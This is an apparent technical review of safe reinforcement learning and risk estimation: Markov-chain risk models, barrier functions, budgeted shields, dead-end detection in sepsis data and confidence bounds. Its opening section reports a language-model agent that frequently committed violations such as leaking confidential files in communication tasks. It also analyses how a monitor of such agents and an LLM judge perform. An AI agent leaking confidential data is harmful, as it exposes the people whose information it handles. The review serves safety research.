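Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on the language model Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. They recorded 357 runs, or traces, averaging 8.3 steps each, and used 285 of them to estimate how often the agent moved from each level to another. The result is a Markov chain, which is what an MDP becomes once the policy is fixed. It describes what this agent tends to do next but does not compare the actions available to it.

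From the mild level, the estimated probability of a violation is 13% at the next step and 46.3% within five steps. Most of this difference comes from risk accumulating over the steps, since five steps with a 13% risk each would have a total risk of about 50%.

From the safe level, the estimated risk of a violation at the next step is 0, because none of the transitions used for the estimates went directly from safe to violated. But multiplying out the published transition probabilities gives a risk of about 27% within five steps, which a check of the next step alone would miss.

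The 46.3% five-step risk from the mild level is an average over very different kinds of work. In research and communication tasks, the risk from that level is 85.1%. In data handling it is between 56% and 67% from any level, and in system administration and code debugging it is below 5%. Mixing the tasks also makes the critical level, at 29.5%, look less dangerous than the mild one.

Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" if its five-step risk exceeds 85%, but an agent in such a state may still be able to avoid the unacceptable outcome. For example, an agent that has read a confidential file can still refrain from sending it. The high probability reflects how this agent usually behaves, and another policy could have a much lower risk from the same state.

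Their monitor looks up the risk for the current level and type of task, and raises an alarm if that risk is above a threshold. On 72 runs kept for testing, it detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. For comparison, they asked another language model, Claude Haiku, to judge each step separately. It detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs. When they also showed it the three most recent actions, detection rose to 57.9%, but false alarms rose to 47.1%.

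These results look like strong evidence for estimating risk over several steps. The number of violations in each category suggests a simpler explanation.

| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flags every research, communication and data-handling task before the agent acts would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Dhodapkar and Pishori chose the test runs so that the proportions of categories and violations stayed the same. The two risky categories therefore contain 36 of the 38 violations in the test set (94.7%) and 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). These percentages are exactly the monitor's results.

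The monitor receives the task category as an input, so its results do not show that the Markov chain contributed anything. Dhodapkar and Pishori also tried a version that uses the previous level and got identical results, as one would expect if the category alone determined the result in almost every case.

The comparison with the language model has another weakness. The labels depend mainly on which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were, so an agent that removed all personal details before sending an email may still count as having leaked them. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this could inflate the violation count in communication tasks. A language model that correctly approved such an email would be marked wrong, whereas the monitor uses the same levels that define a violation.

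In the model, every agent also eventually commits a violation, whatever its current level, because there is a path to "violated" from every other level and no absorbing state represents a completed task. The robot's long-run risk stays below 1 because it can reach the goal and stop. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that real agents also finish their tasks, and that the prediction applies only to agents left running indefinitely without supervision.

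Dhodapkar and Pishori compute their five-step figures by multiplying the transition matrix by itself, which is valid only if the next level depends on the current level alone. A statistical test rejected this assumption. A model that uses only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a model that also uses the previous two. They consider the gain modest and keep the simpler model for its speed. But the history contains information that the pooled model doesn't use. For example, an agent that has gone ten steps without a violation is probably debugging code, and its future risk is much lower than the average.

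In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also learn a Markov chain from recorded runs and test what happens when a monitor based on it intervenes. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to the front door to fetch a parcel are each harmless, but staying away too long while the stove is on is dangerous.

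Adding a counter to the state lets the model handle rules with deadlines. One traffic rule requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds of a green light if nothing is in the way. The counter starts at 100 and goes down by 1 every tenth of a second, and the obligation ends when the car moves. If the time runs out first, the model enters an absorbing violation state. Breaking a rule about a sequence of events then means reaching an unacceptable state, so the usual risk calculations apply.

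The monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes it stricter. Wang and colleagues tested it with a language-model agent doing simulated household tasks. One version of the monitor stopped the agent, and the other added a warning to the agent's instructions and let it continue.

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
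| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

This is better evidence than the results from *SAFETYDRIFT* because it includes the effects of intervening. Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevents almost all unsafe behaviour, but also most of the work. Warning it instead preserves much more of the work, presumably because the agent can still recover from many of the flagged states, for example by going back to turn off the stove.

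Wang and colleagues also tested their monitor in a driving simulator. With θ = 0.7, it gave its longest warning before a collision, 38.66 seconds, but it also raised an alarm on every safe scenario they tried. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but its warnings in the two collision scenarios were 12.57 seconds and 0.34 seconds, the second too short for a car at speed to do much.

Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. They calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, and at least 530 for the household tasks, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true value. Even that guarantee would assume that the Markov condition holds, and they name this assumption as a main threat to their results.

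### Catastrophe without an unacceptable state

Adding history to the state works if someone can specify which histories are unacceptable. That is much harder when the damage is gradual. For example, an agent that is supposed to help build a city in the computer game Minecraft might keep removing blocks to use elsewhere. Losing any one block hardly matters, but after enough steps the city is gone, and there was no obvious moment when a designer could say the catastrophe happened.

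*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe without labelling any states. It compares two reference values with the expected value of everything that happens after an agent is deployed. Value here means total discounted reward according to the designer's true preferences.

The baseline value, V∅, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. A lower value means that the agent has done harm on balance. But a robot that knocks over a vase also brings the value below the baseline, so the definition needs a second value to show how serious the harm is.

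That second value is the orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the expected value of a sequence of states unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, the sequence is random and statistically independent of the true reward function, and its probability distribution is the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For a degree η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

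The limit equals the baseline value at η = 0 and the orthogonal value at η = 1. When the baseline value is higher, η measures how much of the existing world's advantage the agent has undone. That advantage includes what people have already built and the improvements they would have gone on to make.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a grid of 48 × 48 cells. Reward is highest near a randomly placed good cell and lowest near a randomly placed bad cell. Past human activity has brought the state fairly close to the good cell, and without an agent it will tend to move closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to the designer's preferences is as likely to pass near the bad cell as near the good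 one. An expected value of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, and 0.78 or less is 0.9-catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues admit that no path through this grid would feel like a catastrophe. They use Minecraft to argue that a fall to the orthogonal value would be one in a more realistic setting. Their example world has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 types of block. The distinctive part of a Python program that makes every arrangement equally likely is only 12 symbols long. That is too short to describe a park or a building, so the sequence the program produces will almost certainly contain no city.

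The world left by an agent that pursues some other goal will not contain anything the designer detests, since that would take a longer description. This is why Marklund and colleagues prefer the orthogonal value to the worst possible one. A malicious agent might fill the world with the buildings the designer hates most, but they are concerned with an agent that destroys the city as a by-product of pursuing another goal, which is terrible but not the worst possible result.

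The argument about short programs is informal, and it depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect the argument to hold for commonly used languages, but they leave open whether there is a deeper reason why it would.

A limit on the probability of catastrophe also differs from their definition, which averages over possible outcomes. Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 120 in 90% of runs and 0 in the other 10% has an expected value of 108, which is above the baseline. Its performance is therefore not catastrophic to any degree under the definition, even though one run in ten loses everything. The definition is meant for judging a design before anyone uses it, and it allows large gains in some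 runs to offset total losses in others.

An operator who does not accept that exchange could apply the same scale to each run and limit the probability that its value falls below a chosen point. This would restore a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but a run's value depends on all of its states, including future ones. To decide whether the agent may remove one more block, the operator would have to estimate how the removal affects the city's whole future. The operator could not work this out from the probabilities of the next state alone, even if they were exact.

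## Computing risk beyond the next step

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the minimum long-run risk of every state, and can then judge an action by everything that may follow it. Write β(s) for this minimum. It satisfies two equations:

β(s) = 1, if s is unacceptable

β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) × β(s′), summed over every s′, otherwise

The sum is the minimum long-run risk after taking action a. It averages the risks of the possible next states, assuming the agent makes the safest choices from then on.

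For the delivery robot, we can compute the risks by working backwards from the crash, which has a risk of 1, and the goal, which has a risk of 0. The slide always leads to the crash, so its risk is 1. On the ramp, "fast" gives 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 and "slow" gives 0.05, so the minimum is 0.05. At the depot, the bridge gives 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 and the ramp gives 0.05, so the minimum is 0.02. A threshold of 0.03 on these values accepts the bridge and rejects the ramp, whereas the one-step check at 0.01 did the opposite.

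The equations alone don't determine the risk at the goal, because the goal leads only to itself. Its equation is β(goal) = β(goal), which any probability satisfies. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard result that the minimum long-run risk is the smallest solution, so the risk at the goal is 0.

Larger problems contain loops, so working backwards is not enough. Linear programming finds the exact answer in polynomial time but is slow in practice. Most programs use value iteration, which starts with a risk of 1 for unacceptable states and 0 for all others, then applies the equations repeatedly. After n rounds, the result is the minimum risk within n steps.

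| State | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

If the program stops too early, it underestimates the risk. After two rounds, the depot's estimated risk is still zero. Loops can make the error much larger. For example, a machine that never stops running and fails with probability 0.001 at each step has a long-run risk of 1. A program that stops once its estimate changes by less than 0.001 would stop after two rounds and report a risk of about 0.002.

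A safety limit needs an upper bound on the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which adds a second calculation that starts with a risk of 1 everywhere except in states known to be harmless. For the robot, one round of this calculation already gives upper bounds of 0.05 for the ramp and 0.02 for the depot. The true risk lies between the results of the two calculations, so the program can stop when they are close enough.

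If the policy is fixed, there is nothing to minimise and the risks solve a set of linear equations. Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris (2021), in *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains*, give an example that includes loops. From state 1, the system stays put with probability 0.3, moves to state 2 with probability 0.4 and leaves the danger area with probability 0.3. From state 2, it stays with probability 0.4, enters the unsafe state with probability 0.1 and leaves with probability 0.5. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of reaching the unsafe state before leaving, then

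q₂ = 0.4q₂ + 0.1, so q₂ = 1/6

q₁ = 0.3q₁ + 0.4q₂, so q₁ = 2/21

The one-step risk in state 2 is 0.10, but the long-run risk is about 0.17, because the system can stay there and run the same risk again. In state 1, the one-step risk is 0 and the long-run risk is about 0.095.

### Dead ends and later bad luck

Fatemi and colleagues obtain the minimum long-run risk from an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The agent receives a reward of −1 for entering a bad final state and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The highest expected reward it can achieve after an action is then minus the minimum long-run risk of that action. They prove that this risk has three parts:

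minimum long-run risk(s,a) = P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) + M_D(s,a)

As in the security condition, P_D is the probability of moving straight into a dead end and F_D is the one-step risk. M_D is the probability that the next state is neither a dead end nor an unacceptable state, but the run still ends badly under the safest possible policy.

The proof sorts the possible next states into four kinds. A dead end has a risk of 1, so it contributes its whole probability, as does a bad final state. A good final state contributes nothing. Any other state contributes its probability multiplied by its minimum long-run risk, and these products add up to M_D.

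| State and action | Dead end | Immediate bad ending | Later bad luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, bridge | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Depot, ramp | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ramp, fast | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Ramp, slow | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

All of the risk of taking the ramp from the depot comes from what might happen after the first step. A designer who marks the slide as a dead end but checks for dead ends only one step ahead will therefore still find no risk in that action. The check reaches only the ramp, which isn't a dead end because the robot usually gets off it safely.

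Fatemi and colleagues also define a rescue state, from which some policy reaches a good ending with certainty. They solve a second learning problem, with a reward of 1 for good endings, to estimate the highest achievable probability of recovery. This estimate is redundant for detecting dead ends when the values are exact, but it provides a separate check when they are learned.

### Two studies of sepsis

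In 2021, Fatemi and colleagues applied this method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They grouped the 44 measurements in the records into four-hour periods and distinguished 25 treatments by combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarised each patient's history as a state, and two others estimated the risk of death and the chance of recovery after each treatment.

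Estimates from limited data are too noisy to identify states where the risk of death is exactly 100%, so Fatemi and colleagues took the median estimate across the 25 treatments and used much looser thresholds. They raised a red flag when the median risk of death was at least 25% and the median chance of recovery was at most 75%. They warn against interpreting a red flag as a dead end in the mathematical sense.

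The method was tested on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. Of those who died, 32.6% had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors, so the flags clearly help predict who will die. But most of the warnings came late. Among patients who died, 89.3% had no flag in their first eight hours. Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged just over 12% of the treatments they received, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, it identified 2.7% of these patients as in a dead end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

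Because far more patients survived than died, even these low false positive rates can make a large share of the warnings wrong. If the rates applied to everyone in the test group, the 48-hour warning would flag about 8 patients who died and 5 who survived, so it is a poor basis for concluding that a particular patient is beyond help.

Fatemi and colleagues also examined 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag. The estimated values had begun to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the flag, around the time doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The researchers suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead ends. But doctors also treat patients more aggressively when patients are getting worse, and it is hard to separate the two explanations using these records. The researchers did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians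 to review its advice.

The 2023 successor, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to give earlier warnings. It replaced the expected outcome with the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. This average is never better than the overall average, so it gives a more cautious estimate of risk. The paper used hourly records of 6,188 patients with sepsis, of whom 836 died.

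The new method gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the older one. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score separates two groups, was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the older method. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

It is less clear whether the focus on worst outcomes produced this improvement. Each run has only two possible results, death or survival. If the risk of death is 5%, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are deaths, so the conditional value at risk for α = 0.1 corresponds to a risk of 50%. In general, an accurate calculation turns a risk p into p/α, up to a maximum of 1. This makes every patient look riskier but doesn't change their order, except that all patients with a risk above α get the same value.

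The earlier warnings may therefore come largely from a stricter threshold. In a test on a toy grid, the new method gave warnings three steps earlier than the older one. The alarm threshold was 0.15 for the older method and 0.5 for the new one with α = 0.1. If the estimates are accurate, 0.5 on the new scale corresponds to a plain risk of 0.05. In the hospital data, the new method raised flags earlier by about the same amount for patients who survived as for those who died.

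The better separation between the groups must come from more accurate learning, because rescaling cannot explain it. The study tested two changes: learning the full distribution of outcomes, and adding a penalty that keeps the program from overestimating treatments rarely seen in the data.

| | Expected outcome only | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| With penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

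Adding only the penalty to the older method produces about four-fifths of the total improvement.

### Looking ahead a limited number of steps

Calculating the risk of every state is impractical in very large problems. An agent can instead predict a limited number of steps from its current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* justifies this with the example of a driver, who never needs to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop the car.

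The formal assumption is that every dead end leads to an unsafe state within some fixed number of steps H, whatever the agent does. If the dynamics are deterministic, an agent that looks H + 1 steps ahead can avoid all dead ends, because it takes one step to enter a dead end and at most H more to reach an unsafe state.

The slide leads to the crash in one step, so H = 1 for the robot and the rule's suggested lookahead is two steps. This lookahead is too short at the depot because the dynamics are random. The robot moves to the ramp at the first step and may enter the slide at the second. If it does, it crashes at the third.

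| Choice at the depot | Risk within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ramp, then slow | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

A robot that looks two steps ahead would choose the ramp. It has to look far enough ahead to cover both the time in which bad luck can lead it into a dead end and the time from there to the crash.

An appendix to the same paper extends the assumption to random dynamics. It calls a state-action pair p-irrecoverable if its minimum long-run risk is at least p. At p = 0.03, taking the ramp from the depot is p-irrecoverable, but taking the bridge is not. The new assumption is that after any p-irrecoverable choice, the agent reaches an unsafe state within H steps with probability at least q, whatever it does next. This holds for the robot with H = 3 and q = 0.05.

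The appendix then derives a penalty large enough to make the agent avoid all p-irrecoverable actions. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the derivation works only if q × γ^H is greater than p. But q cannot be greater than p, as the appendix notes, so no penalty meets this condition. The argument can be fixed if there is a gap between the risks of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The robot example has such a gap at p = 0.03, because the bridge has a risk of 0.02 and every rejected action has a risk of at least 0.05. The paper reports no experiments with random dynamics.

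Its experiments used four simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, where a violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. Looking 10 steps ahead worked slightly better than looking 5 ahead. The method earned similar or higher rewards than earlier safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. However, the agent had to learn its model of the dynamics, and errors in such a model grow as each prediction feeds into the next, so a longer lookahead reveals more dangers but predicts them less accurately.

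### Removing actions until nothing changes

Another way to take later steps into account is to repeat the one-step check. The procedure, known as pruning, is as follows:

1. Remove every action whose probability of leading to an unacceptable state exceeds ε.
2. Treat any state that has no actions left as unacceptable.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

At ε = 0.03, the slide becomes unacceptable in the first round and the ramp in the second, because "fast" and "slow" both exceed the threshold. The third round removes the ramp from the choices at the depot, leaving only the bridge, which has a risk of 0.02.

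The procedure always finishes, because every round except the last removes at least one of finitely many actions. Afterwards, every remaining state has an allowed action, and each allowed action has a probability of at most ε of leaving the remaining states. The risk within T steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. Without pruning, this bound failed once the robot was in the slide.

At ε = 0, pruning finds exactly the states from which the agent can avoid catastrophe with certainty. At higher values it is often too strict, because it treats a state with no allowed actions as a catastrophe. Suppose the depot had a third action that led to the ramp with probability 0.1 and to the goal otherwise. The action's minimum long-run risk would be 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, a quarter of the bridge's. But pruning at ε = 0.03 would treat the ramp as a catastrophe, calculate the action's risk as 0.10, and remove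 the action.

### A one-step test that bounds long-run risk

It is possible to check only the next step and still bound the long-run risk, if each state has a number that reflects how dangerous it is. Let B be a function that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every unacceptable state.
3. Under the chosen actions, the expected value of B at the next step is never higher than its current value.

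Then the long-run risk from the starting state is at most B(start).

The proof uses the third condition, which implies that the expected value of B never increases from one step to the next. After n steps, it is therefore at most B(start). By then the agent has reached an unacceptable state with some probability r. It cannot leave, so B is at least 1 in those cases and at least 0 in all others. The expected value of B is therefore at least r, so r is at most B(start). This holds for every n, so it also holds for the long-run risk.

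Control engineers call such a function a barrier function. Its values form a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. Bujorianu and colleagues state the result slightly more generally: the risk is at most the highest value of B among the starting states divided by its lowest value among the unsafe states.

To check the result on the robot, suppose a designer guesses values of 0.10 for the depot, 0.08 for the ramp, 1 for the slide and crash, and 0 for the goal.

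| State | B now | Action | Expected B next | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0.10 | Bridge | 0.02 | Yes |
| Depot | 0.10 | Ramp | 0.08 | Yes |
| Ramp | 0.08 | Fast | 0.10 | No |
| Ramp | 0.08 | Slow | 0.05 | Yes |
| Slide | 1 | Any | 1 | Yes |

The goal and crash states lead only to themselves, so B stays the same there. Any policy that uses only the actions that pass therefore has a long-run risk of at most 0.10. The true risks are 0.02 over the bridge and 0.05 over the ramp at low speed, so the bound is correct but loose. The designer could make the bound exact for the slow route by lowering B to 0.05 at the depot and the ramp. If B were 0.02 at the depot, only the bridge would pass.

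As long as the designer checks all three conditions, a bad guess for B cannot produce a false guarantee, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. For example, setting B to 1 everywhere allows every action and proves only that the risk is at most 1.

The ordinary threshold on one-step risk corresponds to a very crude choice of B, which is 1 for unacceptable states and 0 for all others. The expected next value of B is then the one-step risk, so the third condition allows only actions with no immediate risk. A threshold of ε lets the expected value of B rise by up to ε at every step, so the bound after T steps is Tε.

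Huh and Yang use the same inequality to learn safe policies, adapting a method from Chow and colleagues. They start with a policy known to be safe and construct B from its risk plus an allowance for any tolerance the policy leaves unused. They then choose the safest policy that passes the test, construct a new B from it and repeat. If there are no estimation errors, every state whose risk is within the tolerance stays within it, and other states can join them.

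A very cautious agent learns slowly in this scheme because it avoids the edge of the region it knows to be safe, so it never finds out whether the states beyond are safe too. Huh and Yang therefore explore with the riskiest policy that still passes the test.

### Shields with a risk budget

Checking the minimum long-run risk at each step can still let the total risk exceed the threshold. The check assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible later, but at the next step the agent may again choose the riskiest action that passes. With a threshold of 0.10, for example, the robot may take the ramp because going slowly would keep its risk at 0.05, but then go fast, which brings the total risk to 0.10. This is still within the threshold, but a longer series of such choices could exceed it.

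Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this with a shield that keeps track of how much risk the agent may still take. The state includes a budget b, which is the highest long-run risk allowed from that point on. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget b(s′) to every possible next state. The shield permits the choice only if

Σ P(s′|s,a) × b(s′) ≤ b, summed over every s′

b(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

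The first inequality ensures that the average risk budget the agent assigns to the next states does not exceed its current budget. The second ensures that each next state's budget is at least the minimum long-run risk from that state, so the agent can always continue within its budget. If the agent chooses at random between several actions, the first inequality applies to their average.

Suppose the robot starts with a budget of 0.05. It may take the bridge, which requires only 0.02. It may also take the ramp, whose minimum risk is 0.05, but then it has to pass on its entire budget. On the ramp, the slide requires a budget of 1, so "slow" uses 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and is allowed, while "fast" would use 0.10, which exceeds the budget. With a starting budget of 0.06, the robot could go fast with probability 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

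The budget also resolves Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample, where an agent could safely use action c once but not twice, which a fixed list of actions could not express. If the risk limit is 0.3 and leaving the home state S carries a risk of 0.2, the budget in state B can be at most (0.3 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.125. Using c once carries a risk of 0.1 and leaves a budget of at most (0.125 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.028, which is less than the 0.1 risk of using it again.

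Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy learned inside the shield has a long-run risk of at most the starting budget. The budget is never negative, it is 1 in every unacceptable state because β is 1 there, and its expected value never rises. It is therefore a barrier function, and its starting value bounds the long-run risk. The proof does not depend on how well the agent has learned, so the bound applies from the first training run.

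The shield provably doesn't rule out the best solution. If β is exact, the best policy inside the shield earns as much reward as the best policy of any kind that meets the risk limit. If β is an upper bound, the reward approaches that optimum as the bound improves, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. The robot with a limit of 0.02 doesn't meet this condition, because its safest policy has a risk of exactly 0.02. If the computed bound for the depot were 0.0201, the shield would not allow the robot to start.

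They tested the shield with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in six simulated environments.

| Environment | States | Limit on risk | Maximum steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 |
| Colour bomb | 81 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 250 |
| Bridge crossing, versions 1 and 2 | 400 each | 0.01 | 600 |
| Pacman | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

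In the colour bomb and bridge tasks, the agent moves around a grid to a goal while avoiding bombs or lava, and its moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. In Pacman, it collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The positions of the coins do not affect the danger, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues left them out when calculating β, which vastly reduced the number of states.

The shielded agent stayed within the risk limit throughout training in every environment, and in the four grid tasks it earned almost the maximum reward. Two standard methods for constrained problems, CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, also seemed to learn to stay within the limit, but neither earned good rewards in all environments. The shielded agent learned much more slowly than ordinary PPO in the bridge tasks, where an agent that ignores safety can head straight for the goal.

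The shield had an advantage in this comparison because it used the true transition probabilities of the dangerous parts of each environment, while the other methods had to discover the dangers by experience. The results show how useful a correct model is, but not that the shield would beat those methods if it lacked one.

The limit also applies to each run separately, so training that meets it can still include catastrophes. In the smaller colour bomb task, the agent trained for 25,000 steps in runs of at most 100 steps, which makes at least 250 runs. With a 5% risk in each run, an agent could hit a bomb in about 12 of 250 runs and still meet the guarantee. For a robot that is very expensive to replace, the designer would have to divide the acceptable risk among all the training runs.

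### Systems that run indefinitely

These long-run calculations don't help when catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, because β is then 1 in every state. Jang and colleagues compare states in such systems by how quickly the probability of having stayed safe declines. They also argue that bounds based on supermartingales are often too cautious.

Under a fixed policy, the probability of staying safe for t steps from state s is approximately

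c × φ(s) × g^t

when t is large. Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every starting state, φ(s) measures how safe state s is compared with the others, and c is a constant. In a system with finitely many states, one can find g and φ from the matrix of transition probabilities between the safe states. The number g is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and φ is the corresponding eigenvector.

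Suppose a machine is either cool or hot. When cool, it stays cool with probability 0.9 and becomes hot with probability 0.1. When hot, it cools down with probability 0.5, stays hot with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.1. The matrix of transitions between cool and hot has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4), and its largest eigenvalue is about 0.985. In the long run, the probability of survival falls by about 1.5% per step, wherever the machine starts. If φ is 1 for the cool state, it is about 0.85 for the hot one. The probability that the machine is still running after 100 steps is about 23.5% if it started cool and about 20% if it started hot.

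The long-run risk is 1 in both states, but φ still ranks the cool state as safer. Similarly, a higher g indicates a safer policy. Jang and colleagues also define φ for state-action pairs, which an action filter can use to choose the safest of several proposed actions.

The approximation requires that the system can get from any safe state to any other before it fails, and that the largest eigenvalue is clearly separated from the rest. The delivery robot doesn't meet the first requirement, since it never leaves the goal once it arrives. φ also depends on the policy, so it describes how safe a state is if the agent keeps following its current policy. A state may have a low value only because that policy handles it badly.

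Jang and colleagues use neural networks to estimate g and φ from recorded runs, without a model of the dynamics. They report reward and safety comparable to recent methods in simulated control tasks, and they used the estimates to filter the actions of a robot arm preparing food. A ranking is not enough for an operator who needs to keep the risk below 1%. The operator also has to choose a period of operation, because the risk within h steps depends on h even when g and φ are exact.

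## Estimating transition probabilities from observed transitions

The calculations so far used the true transition probabilities, which an operator seldom knows. The operator usually has a record of how often the agent took each action in each state and which states followed.

The simplest estimate of P(s′|s,a) is the observed frequency k/N, where N is the number of times the agent took action a in state s and k is the number of those times it arrived in s′. If a delivery robot has crashed on 6 of 300 bridge crossings, its estimated crash probability per crossing is 0.02, which happens to be the true value.

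Frequencies are least useful when catastrophes are rare. A robot that crosses the bridge 50 times has a 36% chance of never crashing, in which case its estimated risk of crashing is 0. A shield computed from that estimate would let the robot cross no matter how strict the risk limit was.

### What a clean record shows

An upper confidence limit is more informative than a frequency. The exact binomial limit at 95% confidence is the risk p at which a record this good or better would have a probability of only 5%. For 6 crashes in 300 crossings, it is about 3.9%. If there were no crashes in N crossings, the equation is simple:

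(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N

| Crossings without a crash | 95% upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

At one crossing a minute, 3 million crossings take almost six years. If the robot crashes once, the operator needs about 4.7 million crossings to reach the same limit.

The limit can also be wrong. The robot's true risk is 2% per crossing, so it has about a 0.2% chance of completing 300 crossings without a crash. An operator who saw that happen would wrongly conclude that the risk was below 1%. The method keeps the chance of such a mistake to at most 5%, provided that every crossing has the same risk. Crossings in dry weather therefore provide little evidence about the risk on ice.

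The same formula works for whole runs. If a fixed policy completes 300 deliveries without a crash, its long-run risk is below 1% with 95% confidence, and the operator needs no transition probabilities. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, also bound a policy's risk from sampled runs. Much of their guarantee depends on an assumption they call trivial, that the runs seen in training represent those after deployment. A record of whole runs also applies only to the policy that produced them, whereas an operator can use transition counts to calculate the risk of any policy.

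Such a calculation depends on many estimates. If each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, a model with 1,000 transitions could contain dozens of wrong intervals. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the acceptable chance of error among all the transitions. It uses two-sided intervals, which have a slightly higher upper end than one-sided intervals, about 1.2% after 300 clean trials. With a two-sided interval, showing that one transition has a probability below 1% takes 368 clean trials. Showing this for 1,000 transitions with joint confidence takes about 1,055 clean trials each, less than three times as many.

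### Beliefs about the next state

A Bayesian agent starts with a belief about the transition probabilities and updates it after each step. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, use a Dirichlet distribution, which gives each possible next state j a positive number α_j. Each time the agent arrives in state j, it adds 1 to α_j. If α₀ is the sum of these numbers, the belief about the probability of reaching j has

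mean = α_j/α₀

variance = α_j(α₀ − α_j)/(α₀²(α₀ + 1))

Suppose the robot starts with α = 1 for both the goal and the crash, which makes every value of the crash risk equally plausible. After 300 crossings without a crash, α is 301 for the goal and 1 for the crash. The mean crash risk is then 1/302, or 0.33%, and the standard deviation is also about 0.33%. There is a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.99%, which is almost exactly the limit from the binomial formula. A different starting belief, or prior, would give a different answer.

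The risk over several steps depends on multiple uncertain transition probabilities. Mitta and colleagues approximate its mean by calculating the risk from the mean of each probability. To estimate its variance, they weight the uncertainty in each probability by how sensitive the risk is to that probability.

Suppose the robot has gone slowly on the ramp 98 times and slid 4 times, and all 4 slides ended in a crash. The robot does not know that the slide is a dead end, and it starts with α = 1 for each outcome. Its mean estimates are 0.05 for sliding and 5/6 for crashing after a slide, so the mean risk of going slowly is about 0.042. The variances of the two estimates are about 0.00047 and 0.0198. The risk is the product of the two probabilities, so its sensitivity to each one is the value of the other:

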